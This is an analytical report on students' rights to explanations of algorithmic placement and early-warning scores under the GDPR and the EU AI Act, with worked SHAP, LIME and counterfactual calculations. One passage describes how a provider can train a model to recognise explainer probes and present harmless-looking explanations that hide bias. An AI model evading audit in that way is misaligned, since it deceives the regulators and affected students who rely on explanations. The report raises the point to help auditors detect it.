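Article 86 sets no deadline, and Hospes and colleagues recommend applying the GDPR's one-month limit. A month can be too long. In the placement procedure described earlier, advisers decide in week seven and students can return to the standard level until week nine. An explanation sent in week eleven would come too late, so the university should send it with the decision. The same letter could tell students about their right to an explanation, as recital 93 expects deployers to do.

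### How the two rights fit together

| | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An automated decision about the person | A significant decision that the person considers harmful, based on a listed high-risk system's output |
| Must software alone decide? | Yes, though a score on which somebody draws strongly can count | No |
| Who owes the explanation? | Controller | Deployer |
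| Content | The logic actually applied, its significance and its consequences | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Limits | Trade secrets and other people's rights, weighed case by case | Exceptions in EU or national law; no application where other EU law already gives the right |
| Enforcement | Data protection authority, courts, fines, compensation | Market surveillance authority and national courts; fines and compensation depend largely on national law |

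Under Article 86(3), the right applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide it. On one reading, Article 86 does not apply at all whenever the GDPR gives a right to an explanation. The drafting history gives this reading some support, because the Parliament's version applied regardless of the GDPR's provisions and the legislature replaced that wording with the present limit. Hospes and colleagues think that a person can use both rights, since their conditions and content differ. They cite Metikos and Ausloos (2025), who also regard Article 86 as an additional right. The phrase "to the extent" fits their reading better, because it suggests comparing what each law provides.

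The dispute has little effect on the simplest cases. If software removes a student from a course without any human involvement, the GDPR gives the student a right to an explanation, and Article 86 could add only the information that the system decided alone. If a panel really decides, the GDPR normally gives no right to an explanation of the score's logic, so it does not displace Article 86.

The dispute matters when a panel follows the score almost every time. The GDPR may entitle the student to an explanation of the logic behind the score, and Article 86 would add an explanation of how the panel used it. The university cannot use the uncertainty to refuse both explanations. If it avoids the GDPR duty by arguing that the panel made the decision, it can no longer claim that the GDPR displaces Article 86.

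An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 is likely to have a limited effect because the GDPR right overshadows it and because it covers only high-risk systems. The first reason is weaker in education, where staff usually take part in decisions about placement and grades, but the second is a serious limit.

### The placement panel and the tutor

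Suppose the university trained the example model on past students, and a panel of advisers uses it to choose between the standard and foundation levels. The panel reads the flagged student's file and a writing test, looks at the score of 0.62 and chooses the foundation level. The student thinks an extra semester is unjustified and asks for an explanation. Because the panel often departs from the model's recommendations, this is not an automated decision, but Article 86 applies. The university could reply as follows.

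| Text of the reply | Element of Article 86 |
|---|---|
| The model estimated a 62% probability that you would fail at the standard level. Above 60%, it recommends the foundation level. | Role of the system |
| The panel looked at this estimate after reading your file. It was free to choose either level, and this year it rejected 11 of the model's 40 recommendations. | Role of the system: freedom to depart from it |
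| The model used your 4 active days, 2 missed assignments and a school grade one point below average. The missed assignments raised the estimate most. With one fewer, it would have been 43%. | Main elements: data and factors |
| You scored 9 out of 20 in the writing test, and the panel was undecided after reading it. The estimate tipped the decision. | Main elements: the panel's reasons |
| If any of this is wrong, tell us before week nine and a second adviser will look at your case. | Basis for exercising rights (recital 171) |

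On the strict reading of recital 171, the university could claim it owed no reply because the panel did not rely mainly on the estimate. But the estimate changed the outcome, and the student would have learned this only from the reply.

On another course, the same model's scores appear only on the tutor dashboard. The tutor calls the same student, who asks why. Article 86 does not apply, because the dashboard is probably not high-risk and a telephone call has no significant effect. Under the GDPR, the student can still get a copy of the score and the three inputs, but probably cannot demand the logic behind the score.

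Small changes in the facts can leave a student without either right to an explanation.

| Situation | Right to the logic under the GDPR? | Right under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|
| The panel weighs the score with other evidence and chooses the foundation level | Normally not | Yes |
| The panel follows the score almost every time | Probably | Probably, at least for the panel's part |
| The panel ignores a low score and chooses the foundation level because of the writing test | No | Probably not |
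| The panel uses the original example model, whose weights a person made up | Normally not | No, because the model is not an AI system |
| A tutor calls a student after seeing the dashboard | No | No |
| A tutor sees the dashboard and advises a student to withdraw, and the student does | Probably not | Not clearly |

The student has no right under Article 86 if the score comes from the model with made-up weights, even if the score is the same and the panel uses it in the same way. The student who withdraws may suffer the most serious harm in the table, but the university can say that it took no decision and that the student followed advice. Both students can request the data under the GDPR. National administrative law may also require a public university to give reasons for the panel's decision, though probably not for the tutor's advice.

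### When only the vendor knows how the system works

Article 86 requires the university to explain the decision but does not require the vendor to help. The vendor's instructions for use must enable the university to interpret the output, but they describe the system in general and do not explain why a particular student scored 0.62.

The Sofia District Court has asked the Court of Justice whether a court expert who used software to prepare a report must give a full account of the software's algorithm. The question arose in a dispute between two insurers, described in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*. EU Law Radar comments that requiring a full account would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, because vendors would not disclose that much, while not requiring one would let the software licence determine how much anyone could explain.

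In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR requires an intelligible account of how the person's data led to the result, but not necessarily the formula. Hospes and colleagues expect that trade secrets will not justify a complete refusal under Article 86 either. However, Article 86 does not set out how to resolve a dispute over secrecy, whereas under the GDPR the authority or court can inspect the secret and decide what the person may see.

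A university can prepare for this by buying only software that lets staff rerun a score with one input changed. The panel's staff could then find out what drove a student's score without seeing the weights. If the software cannot do this and the vendor will not explain individual scores, the university can explain the panel's reasons but not the score that tipped the decision, so it should not use the system for placement.

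### Can students use Article 86 before December 2027?

According to the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus then postponed the high-risk rules, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a delay to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right to explanation has therefore applied since August 2026.

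Two other provisions make that reading hard to use. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk and which are exempt, is in the postponed part. Until it applies, a student could demand an explanation about a system that will turn out to be exempt. Article 111(2) exempts older systems from the whole Act, not just the documentation duties, and for now it covers every system a university uses today.

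A student therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86 yet, and at a private university that keeps an unchanged system, perhaps never.

The Court of Justice may not settle this soon. In the DZI case, the Sofia court asked whether it could seek an interpretation of rules that do not yet apply, and the case was still pending in August 2026. The same court had sent the first questions about Article 86 in November 2024, in a case where a customer of the telephone company Yettel disputed automatically calculated bills. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists 17 questions, including whether a judge may demand the source code.

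In December 2025 the Court of Justice rejected a second reference in the Yettel dispute as manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not given enough information. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) considers that neither the DZI case nor the first Yettel case can succeed on Article 86 yet. Telephone bills are not on the high-risk list, so even an answer from the Court might not help students much.

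### Where a student can complain

Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act to complain to the market surveillance authority. Students would complain to the national authority. The Commission's AI Office has its own complaint form, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that national authorities handle complaints about other systems.

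The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the Act does not entitle the student to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must investigate a complaint as far as appropriate and tell the person the outcome, and the person can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

Fines also give the right to explanation weaker support. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the list of infringements that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The list includes the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not Article 86. A university therefore risks such a fine if it conceals its placement system, but not if it discloses the system and refuses to explain a decision. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so national law may close this gap. Each state also decides how far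 authorities can fine public bodies, which may include universities.

A student can also go to a national court, because the Act is directly binding and existing remedies remain available (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 170*). Cases against a public university will often go to an administrative court. Compensation is less certain, since the Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's right to damages. Hospes and colleagues reach no firm answer on whether Austrian law would treat Article 86 as a rule that protects individuals, which could support a claim for damages. They also note that consumer organisations can bring collective actions against traders that infringe the Act, which could help customers of a commercial course provider but probably not students at a public university.

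A student often cannot know whether a panel really made the decision, so it is sensible to rely on both the GDPR and the AI Act in the same request. If the university refuses, the data protection authority can at least order it to hand over the score and the inputs, whoever made the decision.

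## How is an explanation of one student's score computed, and how far can it be trusted?

Anyone who has the weights of a small model, such as the example model, can work out exactly how it calculated a score. For a large model, a second program has to estimate the reasons by running the model on altered versions of the student's data, and different programs often produce different reasons for the same score. Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to check, because the university only has to run the model once more. All of these methods describe the model's calculation, but none of them shows why a student is struggling.

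### Exact reasons from the example model

A feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. It needs a comparison, because two missed assignments are only "many" relative to some other number. Suppose the average student on the course has eight active days, half a missed assignment and an average school grade. That student's z is −1.8, and the probability of failing is 0.14. The flagged student's z is 0.5, which is 2.3 higher. Each input's share of the difference is its weight multiplied by the gap between the two students:

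- missed assignments: 0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = +1.2
- active days: −0.15 × (4 − 8) = +0.6
- school grade: −0.5 × (−1 − 0) = +0.5

The shares add up to exactly 2.3, and missed work is the main reason.

A tutor might prefer to compare the student with others who have also missed two assignments. Suppose those students have a mean of five active days and an average school grade, which gives a z of −0.15 and a probability of 0.46.

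| Input | Share against the average student | Share against the average student with two missed assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Missed assignments | +1.2 | 0 |
| Active days | +0.6 | +0.15 |
| School grade | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total difference in z | 2.3 | 0.65 |

Now the school grade is the main reason and missed work plays no part. Both columns are correct. The first explains why the student scored higher than most of the course, and the second explains why the student scored higher than others who missed as much work. If a letter named only the school grade, a student with an unrecorded extension would have no reason to mention the extension. The university should therefore choose the comparison in advance and state it. The average student is a sensible default, since students are flagged from the whole course.

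A counterfactual explanation needs no comparison student. The flagged student's probability falls to 0.43 with one fewer missed assignment and to 0.59 with one more active day. The second figure shows the student how close the decision was, since the platform's failure to record a login on a single day could have changed it. This does not make activity the more important input, because the extra day lowers the probability by less than 4 percentage points, while the assignment lowers it by 20.

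Neither figure shows what causes failure, and the model's weights don't either. The missed assignments may result from an illness or a job that would make failing the exam more likely even if the student had submitted the work.

### Shapley values

The shares above add up because z is a simple sum. They don't add up as neatly for the probability itself, where an input's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs change. Suppose the average student's inputs change one at a time to the flagged student's values. If missed assignments change first, the probability rises from 0.14 to 0.35, or 21 percentage points. If they change last, after activity and grade, it rises from 0.33 to 0.62, or 29 percentage points.

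Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, solve this by averaging over every possible order. The value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the model's prediction when the inputs in S have the student's values and all others have the comparison values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

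For missed assignments in the example model, there are four such sets.

| Inputs already changed to the student's values | Probability before changing missed assignments | Probability after | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1/3 |
| Active days | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1/6 |
| School grade | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.62 | 1/3 |

The weighted average increase is about 26 points. The same calculation gives 12 points for low activity and 10 for the school grade. The three add up to the 48-point difference between the average student's 14% and the flagged student's 62%. The method always accounts for the whole difference, and an input that the model ignores always gets zero.

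Each additional input doubles the number of sets, and therefore the number of predictions. Three inputs require eight predictions, and 42 would require more than four trillion.

### What SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search approximate

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values within a reasonable time. One of them, KernelSHAP, works with any model. It samples sets of inputs, fills in the remaining inputs with values from a background group of other people, and fits a weighted regression to the results. The estimate therefore depends on which sets are sampled and on the background group, which represents the average student.

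TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for random forests and gradient boosting, but the user still has to choose how to treat the inputs left out of each set. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi et al., 2026) describes two schemes. The interventional scheme replaces those inputs with background values, regardless of the values of the inputs it keeps. The path-dependent scheme follows each decision tree and weights its branches by the share of training data that went down them, so it partly reflects which values tend to occur together.

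In the example above, the interventional approach attributes +1.2 to missed assignments, based only on their own weight. But students who have missed two assignments average five active days instead of eight, which raises their expected z by another 0.45. A method that accounts for this connection attributes part of the 0.45 to missed work. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure that the controller actually applied. The interventional approach seems closer to that, because the example model does not use missed work to estimate activity.

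Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck (2026), in *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems*, warn that SHAP assumes independent inputs and can mislead where inputs are closely related. Padi and colleagues reject the claim that either TreeSHAP scheme assumes independence. Even if they are right, explanations can still mislead, because mixing one student's values with another's can produce a student who could not exist, such as one with no active days who has submitted every assignment through the platform. The model's predictions for such students are not based on any real cases.

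LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of the student's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original data. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. They approximate how the original model behaves for data close to that student's.

For small changes to the flagged student's data, LIME should find that each missed assignment raises the probability by about 19 percentage points, each active day lowers it by about 3.5, and each grade point lowers it by about 12. These figures rank the school grade second and activity last, whereas the Shapley values rank activity second. This is partly because LIME's figures are per unit. If active days typically vary by four between students and grades by one point, a typical difference in activity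 changes the probability by 14 percentage points, compared with 12 for grades. The two methods can disagree even about a model with three inputs, because LIME measures how sensitive the score is to each input, while SHAP divides the difference between the score and a baseline among the inputs.

Counterfactual search looks for changes to a student's data that would alter the outcome. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a Microsoft library, searches for examples that cross the cut-off, stay close to the student's real data and differ from each other. For the flagged student, it could return a fifth active day, one fewer missed assignment, or a school grade 0.2 points higher. Each would change the outcome, but which is closest to the real data depends on how the developer weighs a day against an assignment or a grade point.

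### Do the methods agree on real students?

Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Evaluating the Explainers* on five online courses that EPFL, a Swiss technical university, ran between 2013 and 2015. For each course, they trained a neural network to predict who would pass, using 42 weekly measures of behaviour such as time spent on quizzes and the share of videos replayed. They then explained the predictions for 100 students per course, half of whom had passed, and deliberately included students whose results the network had predicted confidently but wrongly.

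The five explainers were LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE and the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM), which looks for changes that would not alter the prediction. Swamy and colleagues limited the sample to 500 students because the counterfactual methods took 30 minutes per student. At that speed, explaining the 300 scores on one course would take 150 hours of computing every week.

For a signal processing course, the five methods' lists of the five most important measures included 13 different measures in total. Full agreement would have produced 5 and no overlap 25. LIME concentrated on a few measures from the second half of the course, while CEM also gave weight to the first week. The two SHAP versions nearly matched, as they should, and DiCE's results were close to theirs.

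The comparison across courses is more troubling because, when Swamy and colleagues plotted all the results together, the explanations grouped by explanation method rather than by course. The choice of method affected the stated reasons more than the choice of course and model. A student could therefore receive a different main reason if the university had bought different explanation software.

The study could not establish which method was right, because nobody knows what a neural network actually bases its predictions on. Swamy and colleagues tried to check the methods with assignments that depended on material from known earlier weeks. For a week-five assignment that built on week four, all three methods they tested gave some weight to week-four work. For week nine the results were mixed, and LIME missed the earlier weeks altogether. This does not prove LIME wrong, since the network may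 not have used data from those weeks. The main comparison used data from entire courses, so the predictions it explained were not early warnings.

#### Stability in newer work

Padi and colleagues studied 2.8 million answers from ASSISTments, a tutoring platform, with a gradient boosting model that predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. TreeSHAP ranked the model's 13 inputs in almost the same order regardless of which students they sampled or which scheme they used. Rank correlations ranged from 0.989 to 1, where 1 means an identical order.

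They also checked that the ranking reflected what the model relied on. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On the larger dataset, removing the five top-ranked inputs and retraining lowered the AUC from 0.777 to 0.647, while removing five random inputs lowered it to 0.750. Two simpler importance measures did about as well as TreeSHAP.

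These results concern the ranking across all students. Padi and colleagues did not test whether the explanation for one student is stable, and they call this the most consequential gap in their work. This stability also matters most for a student who asks why they were flagged.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) repeatedly explained predictions about 120 people in US census data and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP. Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, without retraining the model. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but 45% to 94% had a large change in the SHAP value for age while their predicted class stayed the same. The inputs' order of importance barely changed. A university that sorts school grades into bands could see similar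 effects, so it is safer to give a student the order of the reasons than their exact sizes.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, and that importance scores from DiCE were close to random on one dataset. But SHAP inherits any instability in the model. In an example in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), people of almost the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. Two students with nearly identical records could likewise be told that their activity raised one's score and lowered the other's.

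#### Equally good models with different reasons

Even a perfect explainer describes only the model the institution happened to choose. Kuzilek and Cavuş (2024), in *Rashomon effect in Educational Research*, trained 424 tree-based models to predict results on Open University courses from six demographic inputs, including age, disability and the deprivation level of the student's home area. Depending on the course, 232 to 384 of the models predicted pass or fail about as accurately as the best one. The most important inputs differed among these models. Area deprivation and earlier education usually ranked high, but their importance varied between courses.

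Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could produce substantially different attributions. Tree-based and linear models differed most. A vendor therefore cannot safely explain a gradient boosting score by reading the weights of a logistic regression trained to give the same scores.

A fault in the data can also produce a convincing reason. One of Padi and colleagues' datasets contained duplicate rows, which leaked the answer the model was supposed to predict into an input for recent accuracy. SHAP ranked that input first of 13, which was a fair description of the faulty model. After they fixed the fault, it fell to fifth, and they withdrew their earlier conclusions about when students should practise.

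### Interpretable models and what they cost

A university can avoid estimating reasons by choosing a model whose reasons are exact. Logistic regression is the simplest option. *InterpretML* (2019) introduced a more flexible one, the explainable boosting machine, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, and g converts it to a scale on which the parts add up, like z in the example model. Each fⱼ is a curve learned for one input, and each fᵢⱼ describes how two inputs interact. The curve for active days could fall steeply from zero to four days and then flatten out, which the example model's single weight cannot represent. Staff can read off each part's contribution, but they still have to choose a comparison, so an interpretable model does not determine which reason comes first.

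The objection to such models is that they predict less well. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) calls the trade-off between performance and explanation quality fundamental. *Towards responsible AI for education* (2025) also says that simple models often underperform, although it criticises explanations of opaque models as unstable or unfaithful. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck say the same of simple models in essay grading, where a model has to judge argument and coherence. Early-warning models mostly work with counts and grades, so the loss in performance could be much smaller.

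On student data, the evidence is mixed:

- In Padi and colleagues' study, logistic regression reached an AUC of about 0.75 on both datasets, against 0.79 and 0.78 for gradient boosting. It ranked two or three more pairs in every hundred wrongly. It still beat all the neural networks, though nobody had tuned those for the task.
- *Predicting time to graduation at a large enrollment American university* (2020) found gradient boosting generally better than logistic regression, except for students in their fifteenth and sixteenth semesters.
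- In *Explainable AI and Machine Learning for Exam-based Student Evaluation* (2025), ridge regression, a linear method, was the best predictor of students' grade averages. The researchers then applied SHAP and LIME to it, although a linear model's own weights already give exact contributions.
- Swamy and colleagues (2022) found the largest gap. In their signal processing course, the neural network's balanced accuracy was on average 26.8% higher than that of traditional methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of passing and failing students that a model classifies correctly.

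The neural network used 42 measures for each of ten weeks, and it may have benefited from patterns over time that simpler methods miss. But Swamy and colleagues had first removed the students whom a logistic regression on two weeks of grades predicted would almost certainly fail, which left 19,805 of 75,992. They considered the simpler model accurate enough for the students they removed.

Some researchers try to keep the neural network and build the explanation into it. In *InterpretCC*, Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024) propose a network that first selects a few inputs for each student and then predicts from those alone. They tested it on four online courses, using only the first 40% of each. The table below shows balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The additive network, like the explainable boosting machine, adds up one learned curve per input.

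| Course | Opaque network | Additive network | InterpretCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | 82.8 | 85.2 | 90.8 |
| Geomatics | 73.0 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| Household water treatment | 73.9 | 73.1 | 82.9 |
| African cities | 74.9 | 71.4 | 77.8 |

InterpretCC lost almost nothing on one course and gained on the others, while the additive network lost up to eight points. InterpretCC used only about a tenth of its 45 inputs for a typical student, so the list of reasons is short.

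However, the list is less complete than it looks, because the part of the network that selects the inputs uses all 45, and an input left off the list can still influence which ones are on it. The part that makes the prediction can also be opaque, in which case a student would learn which data the prediction used but not whether each item raised or lowered the risk. That explanation may not meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

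A university with a few dozen meaningful inputs should therefore train an additive model alongside any opaque one and compare them on past students. If the opaque model finds only a few more failing students in a cohort, the university will have trouble justifying its use in decisions that must be explained. For a dashboard that only prompts phone calls, a larger gain could outweigh the weaker explanations. The case for an opaque model may also be stronger when the inputs are raw click sequences.

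### Which outputs can a university rely on?

| Output | What it could support | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The student's inputs and score | Checking for wrong data | The student cannot see which inputs mattered |
| Contributions from an additive model, with the comparison stated | The main reasons for a decision | Another comparison may change their order |
| Counterfactuals that staff have rerun | Showing whether an error changed the result | The student may read a small change as advice |
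| SHAP values for one student | The main reason, if it survives repeated runs | Exact percentages suggest more certainty than there is |
| LIME weights for one student | Exploration by analysts | A second run may give another reason |
| Ranking of inputs across all students | The technical file and staff training | It is not the reason for any one student's score |

Counterfactuals are easier to check than SHAP values, despite DiCE's poor stability. The search may return a different example each time, but staff can confirm any example with one run of the model, which isn't enough to confirm a SHAP value. Staff can also skip the search and rerun the model on the inputs the student might dispute, as in the sample reply to the flagged student.

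The reasons given for a student's score can change each time the explainer runs, because it draws random samples. Software can hide this by fixing the random seed, the starting number that determines which samples are drawn, but the repeated answer is no more reliable than any of the others. A better procedure is to run the explainer 20 times with different samples and background groups, and to name a main reason only if it comes first nearly every time. The university should then save the explanation with the score, because retraining the model can change the reasons for an identical record.

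Proxies for protected traits are harder to spot. If the example model has no input for disability, no attribution method can assign a contribution to disability. A student whose treatment keeps them offline for six days will read only that low activity raised the score. Explanations of individual scores cannot show that this happens more often to disabled students, so the university has to compare error rates between groups, as in the file for the placement model.

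A dishonest provider could disguise a biased model. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that such a model can produce harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, and a provider can train software to recognise these cases and treat them differently. An authority that suspects this should test the model on real student records.

**Reasons a student cannot act on** are common in education because past results predict future ones. Padi and colleagues describe a student who had answered none of 21 questions correctly. The model gave the student an 11% chance of answering the next one correctly, and the two main reasons were both measures of earlier accuracy. These reasons are true but give the student nothing to work on. Developers can restrict a counterfactual search to inputs that a student could still change, and *From Student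 Risk Prediction to SC2R* (2026) proposes checking whether the suggested changes are feasible.

Restricting the search to inputs the student can still improve makes sense for study advice but not for an explanation of a decision. The flagged student cannot change a school grade, but can point out that the admissions office converted it wrongly or argue that the university should not use it. With the restriction, the letter would include advice to log in more often but leave out the grade. The university should write the advice and the explanation separately, and include every input that affected the score in the explanation.

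## Do explanations and human review work as the laws assume?

The GDPR and the AI Act assume that people can understand an explanation and that a human reviewer can correct a mistaken score. The evidence only partly supports both assumptions. Specialist lawyers struggled with the output of standard explanation software, although students rate such output as more useful once a language model has turned it into plain sentences. Tutors and advisers who know their students often act on information that the model does not have. But people also follow wrong suggestions from software, even when the suggestions come with an explanation. Whether early-warning systems help students seems to depend mostly on what staff do after they see the score.

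### What lawyers made of standard explanations

The closest test of explanations against the GDPR comes from lending. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) approached about thirty experts on how the GDPR applies to automated decisions. They received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about 30 minutes each. In the questionnaire, the experts imagined being the legal consultant of a bank whose software, a random forest, had refused a loan to a customer it classified as high-risk.

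Every expert saw a SHAP chart for the model as a whole (global SHAP) and two of three explanations for the individual customer. The three were a SHAP chart for that customer (local SHAP), two altered versions of the customer's data that would have led to approval (DiCE), and a pair of rules, one behind the refusal and one that would have led to approval (LORE). The experts judged each method twice, once for a customer the model had correctly classified as high-risk and once for a customer it had misclassified.

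| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Could an average customer understand it? | Could the customer use it to contest the refusal? | Could the customer check that the refusal was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Generally not | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Divided | Divided | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly not | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Divided | No, or unsure | Divided |

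Too few experts assessed each method for the ranking to mean much. Their overall judgment is more informative because they work on explanations professionally. One interviewee "who has read a paper or two" still found the explanations hard to follow.

The global chart had no information about the customer in question. The other methods gave the experts more of what they wanted but still left out details, such as how a change other than the one LORE suggested would have affected the result. The software described how the model had reached the refusal, but two interviewees also wanted to know why the bank was entitled to refuse a loan on those grounds. State and colleagues recommend combining general and individual information, putting plain text beside the charts, and offering more detail to readers who want it.

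The sample reply to the flagged student would address most of these complaints, since it uses ordinary sentences to give the student's own data, the main reason and the effect of changing each input. But it does not justify anything. If a university used the score for placement, it should also explain why it considers missed assignments a fair criterion and why the cut-off is 0.6. Explanation software cannot supply those reasons, because they are the university's own.

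The study has clear limits for education. Its lawyers were guessing what an average bank customer would understand, and no customers took part. Their answers hardly changed between the correct refusal and the mistaken one. This makes sense if the question is how much information a bank owes, but the study doesn't show whether an explanation helps anyone notice a mistake, as a student with an unrecorded extension would need to. The study also predates *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The small majority for DiCE on contesting a refusal fits the Court's suggestion of a counterfactual explanation, but it was a majority of six people.

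### What students and teachers make of explained scores

Research with students has mostly asked which explanations they like. In *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), a language model rewrote the output of LIME and two contrastive methods as feedback on a student's predicted result, following social science theories of how people explain things to each other. Students who were shown one original explanation and three rewritten ones overwhelmingly preferred the rewritten versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the usefulness of one rewritten version at 4.18, against 3.59 for the originals. The choice of theory made no significant difference, so the plain language probably explains most of the preference. According to *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis that includes the experiment, 114 university students took part.

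This is good evidence that universities should not send students raw charts, but weaker evidence that students understand the paragraphs, because a student can find a paragraph useful and still misread it. A paragraph is also only as reliable as the calculation behind it. If LIME gives a different main reason on a second run, a language model will describe that reason just as fluently as the first.

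Later work has the same weakness. *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025) had 12 participants look at a dashboard with no explanation, with text by teachers and with text by a language model. The questionnaires measured trust and satisfaction, not whether participants had read the data correctly. The thesis describes another experiment, in which participants rated the explanations of four pass-or-fail models, with the caveat that the choice of presentation might have influenced their perception.

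Students who get no explanation may come up with their own. *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable* (2025) reports that dashboards lose their value when students cannot see why they receive a recommendation or connect it to their own learning. Even a label that students understand can do harm. Wisconsin used a system that called pupils "high risk", and in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), former Milwaukee pupil Kennise Perry said of it, "you're already labeling them". One former pupil's reaction does not show how common the feeling is, but it suggests that students may take a predicted probability as a statement about who they are.

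A university could test students' understanding directly and cheaply. It could give twenty students the sample reply and a short scenario in which one assignment had an extension, then count how many spot the error and know what to do about it.

### Tutors who ignore the predictions

The legal tests mainly address staff who follow a score blindly. At the Open University, the more common problem was that tutors did not use the scores. Olney, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?*, interviewed 30 tutors in science, technology, engineering and mathematics who had access to the university's dashboard in 2017–18. The dashboard showed predictions as red, amber or green lights, next to plain data on platform activity and assignment marks.

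Twenty-five of the 30 tutors criticised the predictions, often because of false alarms and missed cases. Most found the plain data more useful. Twenty-one had opened the dashboard to confirm what they already believed about a student. Seven said a prediction had led them to act, or would, when they had no other information. Only one could describe a student who, in the tutor's opinion, had stayed on the course because a prediction revealed an unknown problem. Eleven thought the dashboard had contributed nothing to their support for students, and none of the others called its contribution significant.

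Usage records also suggest limited interest among tutors. Across ten courses, weekly tutor visits fell from 765 in the first 11 weeks to 384 in the next block and 205 in the last, though two courses had ended by then. In 2015–16, 52 of the 58 tutors with access used the prediction data at least once. In 2018–19, after the university had expanded the scheme, 1,159 of 3,491 did. The interviewees were volunteers, so other tutors may have been even less interested.

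Olney and colleagues suggest that tutors distrusted predictions they could not trace, that the data lacked context, and that the dashboard was meant to solve a problem they did not think they had. Many tutors already kept their own lists of which students had logged in, submitted work or answered an email.

An earlier evaluation was more favourable. *Empowering online teachers through predictive learning analytics* (Herodotou, Hlosta and colleagues, 2019) covered 559 teachers, 189 of whom had access to the predictions, and more than 14,000 students on 15 courses. Students did best where teachers opened the system in 10% to 40% of the weeks and contacted flagged students. Their results were significantly better than those of the same teachers' students a year earlier, when the teachers had no predictions. Comparing the same teachers across years partly controls for differences between keen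 and reluctant teachers. But other things may have changed between the two years, and the teachers who used the system moderately may already have been becoming more active.

The two studies are compatible if a few tutors used the predictions well and most did not. The awards the Open University has since reported for the dashboard do not show how tutors use it today.

Tutors who mostly ignore the predictions are making their own decisions, so Article 22 of the GDPR is not a concern. But the university still has to show that scoring is necessary, and if tutors rely on logins and submissions instead of the score, a list of those would serve them just as well.

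### Do advisers and admissions officers correct the software?

The best evidence on advisers comes from Georgia State University. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial that began there in 2016 with 1,037 students, 520 of whom received intensive advising with an early-warning system. Five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with these students and recorded which of 20 types of intervention they used.

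Schechtman and colleagues tested whether advisers used information that no algorithm had. They compared students who looked alike in the university's data and checked whether an adviser's intervention was still related to how the students later did. If it was, the adviser had probably noticed something missing from the data. They found this relationship for five types of intervention, and from this they estimate that about two in three interventions were plausibly targeted using information outside the data. The advisers' notes mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances, the kind of information that would reveal an unrecorded extension.

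Schechtman and colleagues stress that the test is necessary but not sufficient. An adviser can notice something and still choose an unhelpful response. The researchers did not have the scores that the advisers saw, so two in three is not an override rate, and nobody can say how often the advisers disagreed with the scores.

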